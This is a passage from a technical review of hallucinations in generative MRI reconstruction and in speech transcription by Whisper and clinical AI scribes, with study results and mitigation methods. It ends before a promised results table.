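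Using fewer steps also leaves fewer chances to correct the mismatch between the reconstruction and the measured signal. If each correction removes a tenth of the remaining mismatch, 50 corrections leave 0.5% of the original and ten leave 35%. Hospitals would have a strong reason to cut steps, because Jalal and colleagues needed 16 minutes to reconstruct one brain scan, while an ordinary trained network takes seconds.

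### A brain model tested on knees and abdomens

Jalal and colleagues trained their model, which is closely related to today's diffusion models, on 14,539 brain slices from the fastMRI dataset, all with T2 contrast. They tuned its settings on two brain scans at 4x acceleration and used the same settings in every later test. They compared it with VarNet and MoDL, two unrolled networks trained on the same slices, with the untrained ConvDecoder, and with classical ℓ1 minimisation.

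The unrolled networks were trained at 3x and 6x acceleration. On brain scans at those accelerations, they had better SSIM and the generative model had better PSNR. At higher accelerations, the generative model outperformed them. When the group skipped horizontal lines instead of vertical ones, VarNet's images showed artifacts from the skipped lines, while the generative model's images kept their quality.

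The group then tested the methods on other parts of the body. On abdominal scans, VarNet and ConvDecoder lost a lot of quality, but MoDL, ℓ1 minimisation and the generative model held up. Knees were harder for every method, and the generative model scored best at 2x and 4x. Two radiologists and a neuroimaging researcher, none involved in the work, also ranked images from three of the methods without knowing which method had produced each one. The table gives the average rank over 30 rankings per body part, from 1 (best) to 3 (worst).

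| Scans | Generative model | MoDL | ConvDecoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee | 1.17 | 1.87 | 2.97 |
| Abdomen | 1.97 | 1.87 | 2.17 |
| Brain | 1.93 | 2.00 | 2.07 |

The clear win is on knees, and the group counts the other two rows as ties. This is still a good result for a model trained only on brains, since Darestani and colleagues had found that every method they tested lost quality on a new body part. The model probably held up partly because the measurement enters through a formula, so the model doesn't learn to link a sampling pattern to a type of image. At 4x, the prior also has less to fill in than the nominal acceleration suggests, because the scanner uses several receiver coils.

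The results were weaker on fat-suppressed knee scans, where the model did not have the best scores. The group attributes this to noise, which is much higher than in the brain scans. This fits the pattern elsewhere, since a prior learned from brains has more influence on a knee reconstruction when the measurement is noisier. On a separate set of three-dimensional knee scans from Stanford, the group found no statistical difference between its model, MoDL and ℓ1 minimisation. The group simulated the accelerated data by deleting lines from complete scans.

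### What correct sampling guarantees

Jalal and colleagues prove a guarantee for posterior sampling that holds for any forward model. If some method gets within a distance ε of the true image with probability 1 − δ, then a sample from the correct posterior is within 2ε with probability at least 1 − 2δ. For example, if the best possible method has an error below 1 unit in 95% of scans, posterior sampling has an error below 2 units in at least 90%.

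The proof relies on the true image and the sample being independent draws from the same distribution, given the measurement. Each is therefore equally likely to be within ε of the clever method's answer, and when both are, they are within 2ε of each other. The proof fails when the prior is wrong, because the sample then comes from a different distribution.

A second theorem allows the prior to be wrong. If the prior gives images like the true ones only a small probability p, sampling still works but needs extra measurements in proportion to log(1/p). This increase is modest, since log(1/p) is about 14 when p is one in a million and 21 when it is one in a billion. A model trained on brain images could therefore recover images of abdomens, provided it gives them a very small probability and not zero.

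However, the second theorem requires each measurement to be a random weighted sum of all the pixels, while MRI scanners record frequencies. The group points out that the two results can't be combined in general. Suppose the patients' images and the prior's images each consist of a few frequencies, but different ones. A scanner that samples a small share of all frequencies will then mostly record zeros, which fit both kinds of image equally well. These data won't move the sampler away from its prior, so it will return images of the wrong kind that still agree with the data. The evidence for the good results on knees and abdomens is therefore experimental. A later section covers an impossibility result that includes diffusion models.

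### Networks that change only the null part

A stricter way to limit a learned prior is to let it change only what the measurement can't see. In a null-space network, a classical method first produces an image x₀, and the output is

x₀ + P(U(x₀))

where U is the network's proposed change and P keeps only the null part of it. For single-coil MRI, P converts the change to frequencies, deletes those that the scanner recorded, and converts the rest back. With the two-pixel camera, the classical method returns (5, 5). If the network proposes adding (4, −2), which would give the (9, 3) of the first section, P reduces the change to (3, −3) and the output is (8, 2). The sum stays at 10 whatever the network proposes.

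Haltmeier and Hwang prove that such a network has a classical guarantee that its output approaches the true image as the noise shrinks to zero. But the theorem covers only images whose null part matches what the network would add. If the network always adds (3, −3), the guarantee holds for the image (8, 2) but not for (2, 8).

Their small experiment shows both sides. A simulated device sums the brightness in each column, records only some of the columns, and adds noise. The training pictures contain a square with black and white stripes, and the unfamiliar test pictures contain a plain grey square. The table shows the average PSNR in decibels over 20 test pictures.

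| Method | Striped squares, as in training | Grey squares |
|---|---|---|
| Classical (Tikhonov) | 15.5 | 23.7 |
| Unrestricted network | 19.2 | 19.8 |
| Null-space network | 15.9 | 27.3 |

On grey squares, the unrestricted network did worse than the classical method it started from. The null-space network had less than a fifth of the unrestricted network's squared error, but scored worse on SSIM (0.44 against 0.48). On striped squares, the null-space network barely improved on the classical image because it isn't allowed to repair noise or blur in the recorded columns. Haltmeier and Hwang discuss looser versions that allow small changes there, but write that concrete numerical advantages still need to be demonstrated.

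This restriction prevents contradictions with the measurement, but the null-space network can still put stripes in the hidden columns. The stripes would correctly repair a striped square but add false detail to a grey one, and both squares produce the same data.

### A more cautious prior step

Diffusion models have the same weakness in each round of sampling. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates*, from June 2026, traces two types of hallucination, visible artifacts (Type I) and plausible false details (Type II), to the step in which the network moves the picture towards its training images. The sampler then corrects the picture against the measurement, but where the measurement is weak, this correction can't remove what the network has added.

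The paper therefore changes the network's step but not the correction. In each round, the software calculates the network's proposed move, goes a short distance in the opposite direction, and calculates the proposal again from there. It then applies this new move to the original picture. The idea is that a well-supported move should persist after a small change of position, while a chance detail may not.

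The group added this change to DPS and tested it on 1,000 face photographs (FFHQ) and 1,000 varied pictures (ImageNet). In one test the software had to fill in a hidden square covering a quarter of the face, and in the others it had to remove blur. Three readers per test also compared each pair of results with the original photograph and chose the more faithful one. The last column counts the majority choices.

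| Test | PSNR, DPS | PSNR, changed step | Changed step / DPS / tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, hidden square | 19.72 | 20.40 | 102 / 10 / 888 |
| Faces, Gaussian blur | 17.71 | 17.84 | 25 / 4 / 971 |
| Faces, motion blur | 18.56 | 18.69 | 23 / 5 / 972 |
| ImageNet, Gaussian blur | 20.41 | 20.51 | 8 / 3 / 989 |

The largest gain, about 14% less squared error, is for the hidden square, where the prior has the most to fill in. For blurred faces the gain is about 3%. In a test of 1,000 pictures without the originals, readers preferred the new method for 68 and the other method for 6, and the remaining 926 were ties. The abstract reports this as a preference for the new method in 91.9% of cases with a preference. On ImageNet the readers' preference was not statistically significant. In every test, the outputs as a group also became less realistic, as measured by a score called FID. The perception-distortion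 trade-off predicts this loss of realism as accuracy improves.

A tie means only that neither picture was clearly closer to the original. Both could show the wrong eyes, so the study doesn't measure how often either method invents a feature. The group also says its method can't label an individual picture as hallucinated.

### Images that fall between the training images

A diffusion model can also invent things that never occur in its training data. Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, trained models without any measurement, so every error came from the learned prior. In the simplest test, the training data were single numbers clustered tightly around 1, 2 and 3. Among 100 million numbers the model generated, some lay between the clusters, where the training data had none.

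The cause is that the correct score changes abruptly. When little noise is left, a value of 1.4 should move to 1 and a value of 1.6 should move to 2. A neural network learns a smooth version of this jump, so a value near 1.5 can get stuck between the two. When the group replaced the network with the exact score, no values ended up between the clusters. More training data reduced the problem, and fewer sampling steps made it worse, which is another drawback of speeding up a reconstruction.

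The same thing happened with pictures. The group trained a model on images that could contain a triangle, a square and a pentagon, but never two of the same shape. About 5% of the generated images broke this rule. A model trained on 5,000 photographs of hands produced hands with missing or extra fingers.

The group also found that the network's estimate of the final picture settles well before the end for a normal image but keeps changing for an impossible one. Measuring this variation caught 95% of the impossible shape images and wrongly flagged 5% of the good ones. Since only about 5% of the images were impossible, roughly half of all flags would be false alarms. On the images of hands, it caught 80% and wrongly flagged 19%.

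In a reconstruction, this flag would be most useful for catching anatomy that can't exist. It would probably miss a normal-looking vessel that the patient doesn't have, because the estimate can settle on a plausible but false vessel just as it does on a real one.

### The hallucination index

To put a number on invented content, Tivnan, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination Index*, compare two sets of images. One contains repeated reconstructions of the same object, each from a new noisy measurement. The other is a reference made without any network, by adding noise to the true image until it looks as noisy as the reconstructions. The index is the Hellinger distance between the two distributions p and q,

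H = √(1 − ∫√(p·q))

which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

Suppose a network shifts one pixel's brightness by one standard deviation of the remaining noise. The index is then 0.34. If further denoising halves the noise but leaves the false shift, the index rises to 0.63. The same false detail counts for more because the viewer sees less noise that would suggest the pixel is unreliable.

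The group simulated fast electron microscope scans of brain tissue, with 1,000 test images and 64 noisy measurements of each. Running more denoising steps lowered the squared error but raised the index, while a better measurement lowered both. Stopping early therefore leaves some grain but fewer invented structures. The index also captures structures invented in images that have noise but no missing data, such as the false loops in the microscope images. The null-space maps of Bhadra and colleagues can't show these.

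But the index needs the true image, and it is always 100% for a method meant to return a noiseless picture, which includes most of the methods in this section. *On hallucinations in AI-generated content for nuclear medicine imaging (the DREAM report)* (2025) therefore describes the original formula as too closely tied to one family of diffusion models. It recommends calculating the index on small patches, and in its example of denoised PET images, the model with fewer false structures had the lower index. Kc and colleagues similarly object to using a single score for a whole image, because the correctly restored parts tend to dominate it. That may explain the U-Net's surprisingly good index in their MRI test.

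### The spread of repeated samples

A user who doesn't have the true image can run the sampler many times and see where the results differ. If the prior and the sampling are both correct, the true image is statistically another sample, so its typical distance from the average equals the spread of the samples.

Jalal and colleagues drew 48 sample reconstructions of a knee with a torn meniscus, a piece of cartilage in the joint, from 4x accelerated MRI data. A map of how much the samples varied looked much like the map of the actual error. The samples also showed the tear, with little variation, although the model's training set contained no knees. This is encouraging, but the group judged the match between the maps by eye on a few examples.

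A stricter test checks coverage, or whether regions that should contain the truth 90% of the time actually do. Zach and colleagues report that earlier coverage tests often found diffusion methods overconfident. Because those tests used a collection of images in place of the true prior, they built a benchmark from artificial signals with a known prior, for which a slower classical algorithm can draw correct samples. They can also replace the network with a nearly exact denoiser, so that any remaining error comes mostly from the approximate correction rather than from what the network learned.

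*DAPS++* (2025) offers a reason for the overconfidence. It cites studies in which DPS behaved more like a search for the single most probable image than like a sampler. With the earlier ±1 signal and a sensor that is right 90% of the time, a correct sampler returns the less probable sign in one run out of ten. A method that always picks the more probable sign gives the same answer on every run for a given reading, but it is wrong in a tenth of cases. Conformal prediction can widen a spread that is too narrow, though only for patients like those used in the calibration.

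Even a perfect sampler can give wrong results with little spread if its prior is wrong. Suppose an 8x scan skips a frequency that typically has a strength of 0.1 in the training images but has a strength of 3 in this patient. All 48 samples will have a value near zero at that frequency, with a spread of about 0.1 and an error of about 3. Every sample also fits the recorded data, so drawing more samples would not reveal the error, but recording that frequency would.

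## Speech transcription that writes words nobody said, 2022–2026

The samplers in the previous section could compare each image with the recorded data because a formula describes how an MRI scanner turns an image into data. No such formula connects text to speech sounds, so a recogniser has no simple way to test whether its text would have produced the recording. Most transcripts from Whisper, OpenAI's recogniser, are accurate, but some contain a fluent sentence that nobody spoke.

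### How Whisper writes a transcript

As the first section explained, Whisper's encoder turns each 30-second window of sound into numerical features, and its decoder writes the text. Radford and colleagues designed the decoder to work in these steps:

1. The decoder predicts the language or a marker that means "no speech".
2. For every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one, it calculates a probability from the features and from the text so far. In the simplest mode it adds the most probable token, then repeats the calculation until it reaches an end marker.
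3. The text of one window can serve as context for the next.

The text so far helps when the sound is unclear. Suppose a word could be "dose" or "those", and the preceding words make "those" ten times as likely. If the recording is clear and fits "dose" a thousand times better, the odds are 100 to 1 for "dose". If the speaker mumbles and the sound fits "dose" only twice as well, the odds are 5 to 1 for "those". If a passing lorry drowns out the word, the sound fits both equally well, and the odds stay at the 10 to 1 for "those" that the preceding words gave. Whisper doesn't separately calculate how likely a word is and how well it fits the sound, but training pushes its probabilities towards the product of the two. The decoder therefore works as a prior over language, and its influence grows as the sound gets weaker.

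Radford and colleagues trained their network on transcripts from the internet, where subtitles can contain text that nobody is saying at that moment, such as thanks to the viewers over closing music or the subtitler's name. A network trained on such pairs can learn to write these phrases when there is no speech, even though silence should be easier to transcribe than a mumbled word, since a quiet recording is good evidence that nobody spoke. The training also included some silent windows to teach the network the no-speech marker.

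Once the decoder has written "thank", the word "you" is almost certain to follow, whatever the recording contains. This also weakens Whisper's main safeguard. Radford and colleagues found that the no-speech marker was not reliable enough on its own, so the software treats a window as silent only if the marker's probability is above 0.6 and the average log-probability of the text is below −1. If the first word of "thank you for watching" has a probability of 0.2 and each of the other three has 0.95, the average log-probability is −0.44, and the phrase passes as speech even when the marker's probability is above 0.6. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026) point out in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* that the same decoder produces both the text and the evidence used to decide whether there was any speech.

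Recognisers with a weaker language prior may fail differently. In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested two recognisers of other designs, CTC and RNN-T. When they bypassed the last block of the encoder, so that the rest of the network received poorly processed sound, the output became garbled or repetitive. None of the 354 outputs they judged was a fluent fabrication. This fits the idea that fluent invention needs a strong language model, although they damaged the encoder on purpose and did not test Whisper.

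### Mishearing, looping and invention

A speech recogniser can mishear words, repeat a phrase it has just written (looping), or invent text that resembles what the person said in neither sound nor meaning. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025) gives "this guy" for "the sky" as an example of mishearing. Some researchers, including Barański and colleagues, count looping as a type of hallucination. But a reader can see a loop at once, and Whisper's software checks for loops by testing how far the text shrinks under file compression. That check doesn't catch an invented sentence, which compresses no better than a real one.

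Word error rate, the usual score, is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken, so it counts every error equally. Koenecke, Choi and colleagues note in *Careless Whisper* (2024) that a reader can guess that "orchestra violence" means "orchestra violins", but a made-up quotation can permanently change the reader's view of the speaker.

Inventions are also too rare to affect the word error rate much. In the interviews that Koenecke and colleagues studied, each clip had about 14 spoken words, and 1.4% of the transcripts contained an invention. If each invention added ten words, the word error rate would rise by only one percentage point. That would be hard to notice, since Whisper's rates on two standard collections of telephone conversations were 14% and 18%. Loops, by contrast, can raise the rate a lot. When Barański and colleagues added non-speech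 sounds to short clips of speech, the word error rate reached 105%, which is possible because added words can outnumber the spoken ones. The rate is undefined for a recording without speech, because the formula divides by the number of spoken words.

Researchers have tried other text scores, but according to *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (2026), nobody has properly verified whether these scores can tell invented words from misheard ones in spontaneous speech.

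### Interviews with people who have aphasia

In April and May 2023, Koenecke and colleagues ran Whisper on nearly 40 hours of interviews, cut into 13,140 clips of about one sentence each. The interviews came from AphasiaBank, a research archive of speech from people with aphasia and a control group without it. Aphasia is a language disorder that follows a brain injury, often a stroke, and makes it harder to speak.

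To find invented text, they looked for clips whose two transcripts differed by several words and were longer than the human transcript. In one clip the speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter", but one run added a mixing bowl with softened butter and the other added an egg wash. After checking by hand, they confirmed invented text in 187 clips, or 1.4%. Some of these clips had it in only one run, so 312 of the roughly 26,000 transcripts, or 1.2%, contained invented text.

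Of those 312 transcripts, 38% contained something the group classed as harmful. Violence, sexual innuendo or a demographic stereotype appeared in 19%, a false name, relationship or state of health in 13%, and wording that implied a false authority, such as a video host's phrases or a web address, in 8%. One transcript added a killing to a story about a boy and an umbrella. Another added an invitation to visit the website of FEMA, the US disaster agency, after a sentence about a ball going through a window.

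The count is probably too low because the method misses invented text that was the same both times, and stock phrases like "thank you for watching" are the most likely to repeat. Comparing several networks or samples has the same weakness, because agreement can hide a shared error. The group was surprised that the text varied at all, since they had chosen a setting meant to minimize randomness. Whisper's fallback may explain the variation. According to Radford and colleagues, the software tries again with more randomness when a text looks improbable or repetitive, and weak sound is likely to trigger this.

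Invented text appeared in 1.7% of clips from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of control clips. The difference was similar, 1.8% against 1.1%, among speakers matched for age, education and other characteristics. Koenecke and colleagues suggest that pauses are a cause, because the aphasia clips had no voice 41% of the time, compared with 15% for the control clips.

Pauses are probably only part of the explanation. In the study's statistical model, a rise in silence from 15% to 41% multiplies the odds of an invention by about 1.3. Having aphasia multiplies them by a further 1.4, though that estimate is less certain. Within each group, clips with inventions had only slightly more silence than the others (42.4% against 40.6% for aphasia, and 16.2% against 15.4% for controls). Clips with more words also produced more inventions, which pauses can't explain.

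In December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, the group reran the 187 clips. Only 12 still produced invented text, 9 of them from speakers with aphasia. Chance can't explain most of this drop, since these clips had produced invented text in 83% of the original runs. The group also reran 250 random clips and found one new case. That sample is too small to give a useful rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 2%.

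Koenecke and colleagues also ran the 187 clips through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI and found no comparable invented text. They concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. But they had chosen these clips because Whisper failed on them, and another company's system might fail on different ones.

### Recordings with no speech at all

If nobody speaks in a recording, any transcribed text is an error, so researchers can count invented transcriptions without a human transcript. Barański and colleagues took sound files from four public collections, removed those whose labels suggested speech, singing or music, and added silence and artificial noise, for a total of 301,317 files. Whisper's large-v3 model produced words for 40.3% of them.

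The range of phrases was narrow. "Thank you" made up 25% of the outputs and "thanks for watching" another 10%. "Subtitles by the amara org community", a credit from a subtitling site, appeared in about 560 transcripts. Hardly anyone says such a line aloud, so these credits are good evidence that video subtitles were a source of the invented text. Koenecke and colleagues cite reports that OpenAI used Whisper to transcribe over a million hours of YouTube videos. This is weaker evidence because it concerns what Whisper transcribed, not what it was trained on.

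The group then cut or extended 200 of the files to fixed lengths.

| Length of clip | Files with invented text | Share of inventions among the 30 commonest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 52% | 84% |
| 10 seconds | 12% | 47% |
| 20 seconds | 27% | 48% |
| 30 seconds | 62% | 85% |

Whisper invented text most often on very short and very long clips, mainly stock phrases. The same sound usually led to different text when its length changed, so the sound itself didn't determine the words. The group suspects that Whisper's extra rules for recordings longer than one window are part of the cause, but those rules can't explain the high rate for one-second clips.

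Whisper also made these errors when the audio contained speech. The group took 80 clips that Whisper had transcribed correctly and added non-speech sound before them, after them or both. With 10-second additions, 12% of the transcripts contained a loop or a known stock phrase, and with 30-second additions 45% did. Most of these errors were loops. Adding pure silence had nearly the same effect.

The 40% figure doesn't apply to ordinary use, because most people transcribe recordings in which somebody speaks. Some of the outputs, such as "meow", also describe the sound. But the problem occurs in practice too. *Robocalls* (2026), a study of automated phone calls, found that "thank" was by far the most common word in Whisper's transcripts of calls with little speech. The researchers therefore excluded calls that were less than a quarter speech.

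Larger models don't reliably invent less text. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala compared three sizes of Whisper on non-speech recordings. On a collection of city sounds, the small model wrote text for 12% of the files, the medium one for 15% and large-v3 for 76%. On another collection, the medium model was the worst. Radford and colleagues had already noticed that larger models confuse similar-sounding words less often, but that many of the remaining errors, including transcripts unrelated to the audio, had little to do with perception.

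### Newer recognisers and their makers' figures

OpenAI now offers Whisper users a replacement, as its *Migrate from Whisper to GPT-Transcribe and GPT-Live-Transcribe* (2026) explains. But Whisper is still widely used, and *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out that other recognisers, such as Distil-Whisper, were trained on its transcripts, so its faults can spread.

Tests from 2026 show that speech recognisers from companies other than OpenAI also invent text. *HALAS* (2026), a collection of real speech in which people marked the invented text, found inventions in all seven recognisers it covered, and a few phrases again dominated. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), which is about whispered speech rather than OpenAI's Whisper, includes a test on files that contain only noise. Three recent recognisers, Qwen3-ASR, Seed-ASR and FunASR, wrote text for 25% to 29% of these files, and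 a fine-tuned version of Qwen2-Audio did so for 35.5%.

General audio models, which answer questions about a recording, can fail in the same way. In one example from *HalluAudio* (2026), researchers played models a clip without intelligible speech and asked what the speaker said. An audio version of GPT-4o answered with a sentence about tuition fees, Gemini 2.5 Flash with one about a film, and a smaller model with "Thank you for watching!" The test is harder because the question implies that there is a speaker, but one model correctly reported white noise.

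Companies behind the leading commercial services mostly publish word error rates. In a 2026 ranking that The Decoder reports, ElevenLabs had 2.3%, Google's Gemini 3 Pro 2.9% and Mistral's Voxtral Small 3%. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Transcribe-2 is the fastest, most accurate and cheapest speech recognition model* (2026) also relies on benchmark accuracy. For the reasons above, these scores don't measure how often a service invents a sentence. OpenAI has published a figure for invented text. According to Aigazine, its December 2025 transcription model hallucinated 89% less than the older Whisper service on noisy recordings in internal tests. If the same reduction applied to the files of Barański and colleagues, about 4% would still produce text.

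Word error rate can also hide missing speech. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a November 2026 test of dictation systems, found that Zoom and OpenAI's GPT-Live had almost the same rate on quietly recorded English, 7.4% and 7.3%. When people whispered, GPT-Live's rate was 8.8% and Zoom's was 34.7%, with missing words making up nearly all of Zoom's errors. A dictated letter can read well even with a sentence missing, so the reader may not notice the loss.

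### Transcripts in hospitals

In October 2024, the Associated Press interviewed more than a dozen engineers, developers and researchers who had found invented passages in Whisper's transcripts. According to the version in Fortune (2024), these included racial commentary, violent rhetoric and imagined medical treatments. The report contrasted them with OpenAI's claim of near "human level robustness and accuracy". That claim rests on word error rates, on which Whisper came close to professional transcribers. The paper that introduced Whisper had already listed "complete hallucination" among its remaining problems.

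Since then, health services have widely adopted AI scribes, which record a consultation, transcribe it and write a note for the patient's record. In January 2026, NHS England urged providers to use them and published a list of 19 self-certified suppliers, according to Healthwatch North Yorkshire's *AI in NHS care* (2026). Stanciuc's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (2026) reports that 27 scribes were in use in England by August.

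Stanciuc describes cases collected by Healthwatch England, the national patient watchdog. One patient's note recorded demyelination, the nerve damage found in multiple sclerosis, when the result had been "null demyelination". One AI scribe swapped a drug for one with a similar name, and a second recorded advice to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor mentioned. In Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), a patient who was also a healthcare professional describes noticing a false diagnosis in a summary.

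These cases don't give an error rate. Healthwatch England commissioned a representative poll of 4,039 adults, but it asked about attitudes, and the 44 personal stories came from people who chose to send them in. Of the 2,795 people polled who had an appointment in the past year, nearly 90% weren't aware of a scribe being used. Many of them may not have had one, but those who did would have had no particular reason to check their notes for its errors.

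### Errors of the model that writes the note

A scribe usually uses a recogniser to produce the transcript and a language model to summarise it. The swapped drug looks like a mishearing, but either stage could have dropped "null" or added the Prozac. A clinic that keeps only the finished note can't find out which, because it would need the recording and the transcript.

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) partly separates speech recognition errors from errors introduced in writing the note. The study gave three commercial scribes the same 142 consultations, some recorded and some scripted, and found at least one verified error in 31.3% of the resulting 565 notes. Scribe A received finished transcripts instead of audio, so speech recognition can't have caused its errors, yet 21.3% of its notes had at least one. Better recognition alone would therefore not eliminate errors.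 For the two scribes that received audio, the figures were 40.4% and 42.3%, but the products differ in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure how much speech recognition contributed.

The language model has its own prior about what a clinical note contains, normally a name, a date and an examination, and the scribes often filled these in when the consultation hadn't supplied them. One patient whose name was inaudible was recorded as "Gemzar", a chemotherapy drug. In a consultation about chest pain, the answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and the note recorded a definite aspirin allergy, which could lead doctors to withhold a drug the patient needs. After ten consultations in which no examination took place, notes from the two listening scribes described examination findings.

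The scribes had no access to patient records, which would often supply a name and a date. Excluding errors in identity and dates lowers the share of faulty notes from 31.3% to 24.8%.

The result also depends heavily on how strict the reviewers are. One AI model proposed 13,678 possible errors, of which 5,898 passed its own filter for importance. The same model and one from another developer then tried to refute each of these, and a third model settled their disagreements, which left 618 errors. When the group reviewed a sample again with a more lenient instruction, the share of notes with an error rose from 28% to 97%. Two clinicians who checked samples confirmed 32 of 33 surviving errors, but they also judged all 13 rejected ones they checked to be real. The strict count therefore probably misses real errors, but the lenient count includes many minor ones.

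There were no doctors' notes for comparison, and Healthwatch England also considers it unclear whether scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe company's comparison in which 31% of its AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits contained hallucinations. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), a trial in real clinics, found that more than 80% of AI notes had no significant errors, but a few had errors that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected them.

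Developers usually offer the reassurance that a clinician signs every note. Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, also relies on this review in its position that scribes that only summarise consultations are not medical devices. Fox and colleagues did not measure how many of the errors a signing clinician would catch.

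## Detecting and removing invented transcripts, 2025–2026

A clinician who signs an AI scribe's note can spot an invented sentence only by remembering the consultation or replaying it, so developers have looked for ways to stop invented text earlier. Some add checks around the speech recogniser, and others change the recogniser itself. Most of the published work covers Whisper and recordings without speech, where inventions are easy to count.

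### Checks around the model

In the earliest check, a small separate program called a voice activity detector marks the parts of a recording that contain speech, and only those parts go to Whisper.

OpenAI's own transcription program then checks Whisper's output. It treats a window as silent only if the no-speech marker has a high probability and the text has a low one. It also compresses the text to detect loops. If the text shrinks to less than about 42% of its length (a ratio above 2.4), it is probably repetitive, and the program tries again with more randomness. The GDELT Project's *Experiments with Whisper ASR* quotes Whisper's makers as saying that the later attempts are less likely to loop but also less likely to be correct.

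Whisper's silence check discards a window only when the no-speech marker has a high probability and the text has a low one. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) report in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* that Whisper often gives invented text a high probability and the no-speech marker a low one. When Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala lowered the no-speech threshold from 0.6 to 0.5 for large-v3, the average rate of invented text on three collections of sounds fell only from 47.2% to 46.0%. For the medium model, a threshold of 0.4 cut the rate from 29.5% to 13.1%, but Whisper wrongly rejected 0.8% of real speech, up from 0.1%.

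The last check removes known phrases from the finished transcript. Barański and colleagues built a list of phrases that Whisper often produced from non-speech sounds, such as "Thanks for watching". They left out phrases that are common in ordinary English, including "Thank you", the one Whisper invented most often. They then tested several checks on short speech clips with other sounds added.

| Check | Transcripts with a loop or listed phrase | Word error rate |
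|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 104.8% |
| Skipping silences over 20 seconds | 14.6% | 39.8% |
| WebRTC voice detector | 12.5% | 68.3% |
| Silero voice detector | 0.2% | 8.0% |
| Removing loops and listed phrases | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| Silero, then removing loops and phrases | 0.0% | 6.5% |

The zeros are true by definition, since the group counted only loops and listed phrases, and the method deletes both. The word error rate is more informative and shows that most of the improvement came from a good voice detector.

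Voice detectors can be much worse on difficult sounds. *Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025) reports that a version of Silero classified only 61% of recordings correctly in a collection of environmental sounds, so up to 40% of such noise could reach Whisper as speech. Phrase lists fail when Whisper writes something that isn't on them. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala made their own list of eleven phrases from one collection, but on a collection of city sounds it lowered the rate of invented transcripts only from 76.1% to 75.4%. Wang and colleagues found that for 55% of those city sounds, Whisper large-v3 wrote only the word "so", which a phrase list can't safely delete from every transcript.

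### Serving software without the checks

The checks on silence and loops belong to the program around the model, so a company that downloads only the model doesn't get them. Companies with many users often run Whisper on serving software such as vLLM, which has its own transcription code. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, by Husein Zolkepli of the Malaysian company Scicom, points out that vLLM has no settings for the no-speech, log-probability and compression thresholds, or for stopping the text of one window from influencing the next.

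vLLM's documentation, *Speech to Text APIs*, says the detailed output doesn't support the no-speech probability. The example output includes the other two scores, so a customer could rebuild the loop check but not the silence check. vLLM's public list of wanted features includes a voice detector and gives invented text over background noise as the reason.

Cloudflare, by contrast, lets customers of its hosted Whisper set all three thresholds. According to OpenAI's *Create transcription*, its hosted Whisper returns the scores for each segment of text, but two newer models, gpt-4o-transcribe and gpt-4o-mini-transcribe, offer only a plainer format without them. A hospital could therefore lose a safeguard by changing provider, even if it kept the same model.

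### Different rates for the same sounds

Researchers count invented transcripts in different ways, so the same model can have very different published rates. On 8,732 city sounds, large-v3 invented text for 99.97% of the files according to Wang and colleagues, 95.98% according to Aparin, Popov and colleagues, and 76.08% according to Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala.

Studies count invented transcripts differently, so comparisons within one study are much safer than comparisons between studies. Wang and colleagues counted every transcript that wasn't empty. Aparin, Popov and colleagues counted files that passed Whisper's silence check, whatever the text. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala discarded every transcript with a no-speech probability above 0.6, even if the text itself was probable, which is stricter than Whisper's normal rule. Counting punctuation as text also raises the rate. On 42 silent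 clips, Zolkepli found that large-v3 wrote words for 61.9% but wrote something, sometimes only a full stop, for all of them.

### Retraining and switching off attention heads

Checks can only discard text that Whisper has already generated, so several groups have tried to change how it generates text. Wang and colleagues switched off some of the decoder's attention heads, which set how much each earlier word influences the next one. Large-v3's decoder has 20 heads in each layer. Switching off those numbered 1, 6 and 11 lowered the rate of invented text on city sounds from 99.97% to 24.10%, but raised the word error rate on clear audiobook recordings from 2.1% to 3.6%.

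The group then switched the heads back on and retrained only those three on 105 hours of non-speech sounds, each paired with an empty transcript. This lowered the rate to 15.51%, and the word error rate rose only to 2.2%. When they retrained the whole decoder the same way, the rate fell to 0.01%, but the word error rate on speech was 100%, the same score as a recogniser that returns nothing.

Loops may have a narrower cause. *Beyond Transcription* (2025) reports that, on 102 recordings that tended to make Whisper loop, intervening on one of 640 attention heads reduced the repetition by 78.1%. This head connects the text to the sound, whereas the heads in the *Calm-Whisper* experiment connect the text to earlier words.

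### Steering with a sparse autoencoder

Aparin, Popov and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to change Whisper's internal signals while it ran, without changing its parameters. A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents a model's internal signals as a combination of a few "features" out of thousands, and can turn these features back into the original signals with little loss. Because only a few features are active at once, some correspond to things a person can recognise, such as laughter.

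The group trained a simple classifier to predict from these features whether a non-speech recording would get past Whisper's silence check, and a few features were enough. The software then shifts the most predictive features, 25 for Whisper small and 10 for large-v3, in the direction the classifier associates with rejected recordings. Each shift is a chosen number α times the feature's average strength, so if α is 3 and the average strength is 0.2, the software adds or subtracts 0.6. It then turns the features back into signals, and the transcription continues.

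The table shows the share of 26,963 non-speech files that passed the silence check, the word error rate on difficult English audiobook recordings, and the share of wrong characters in transcripts of Chinese speech.

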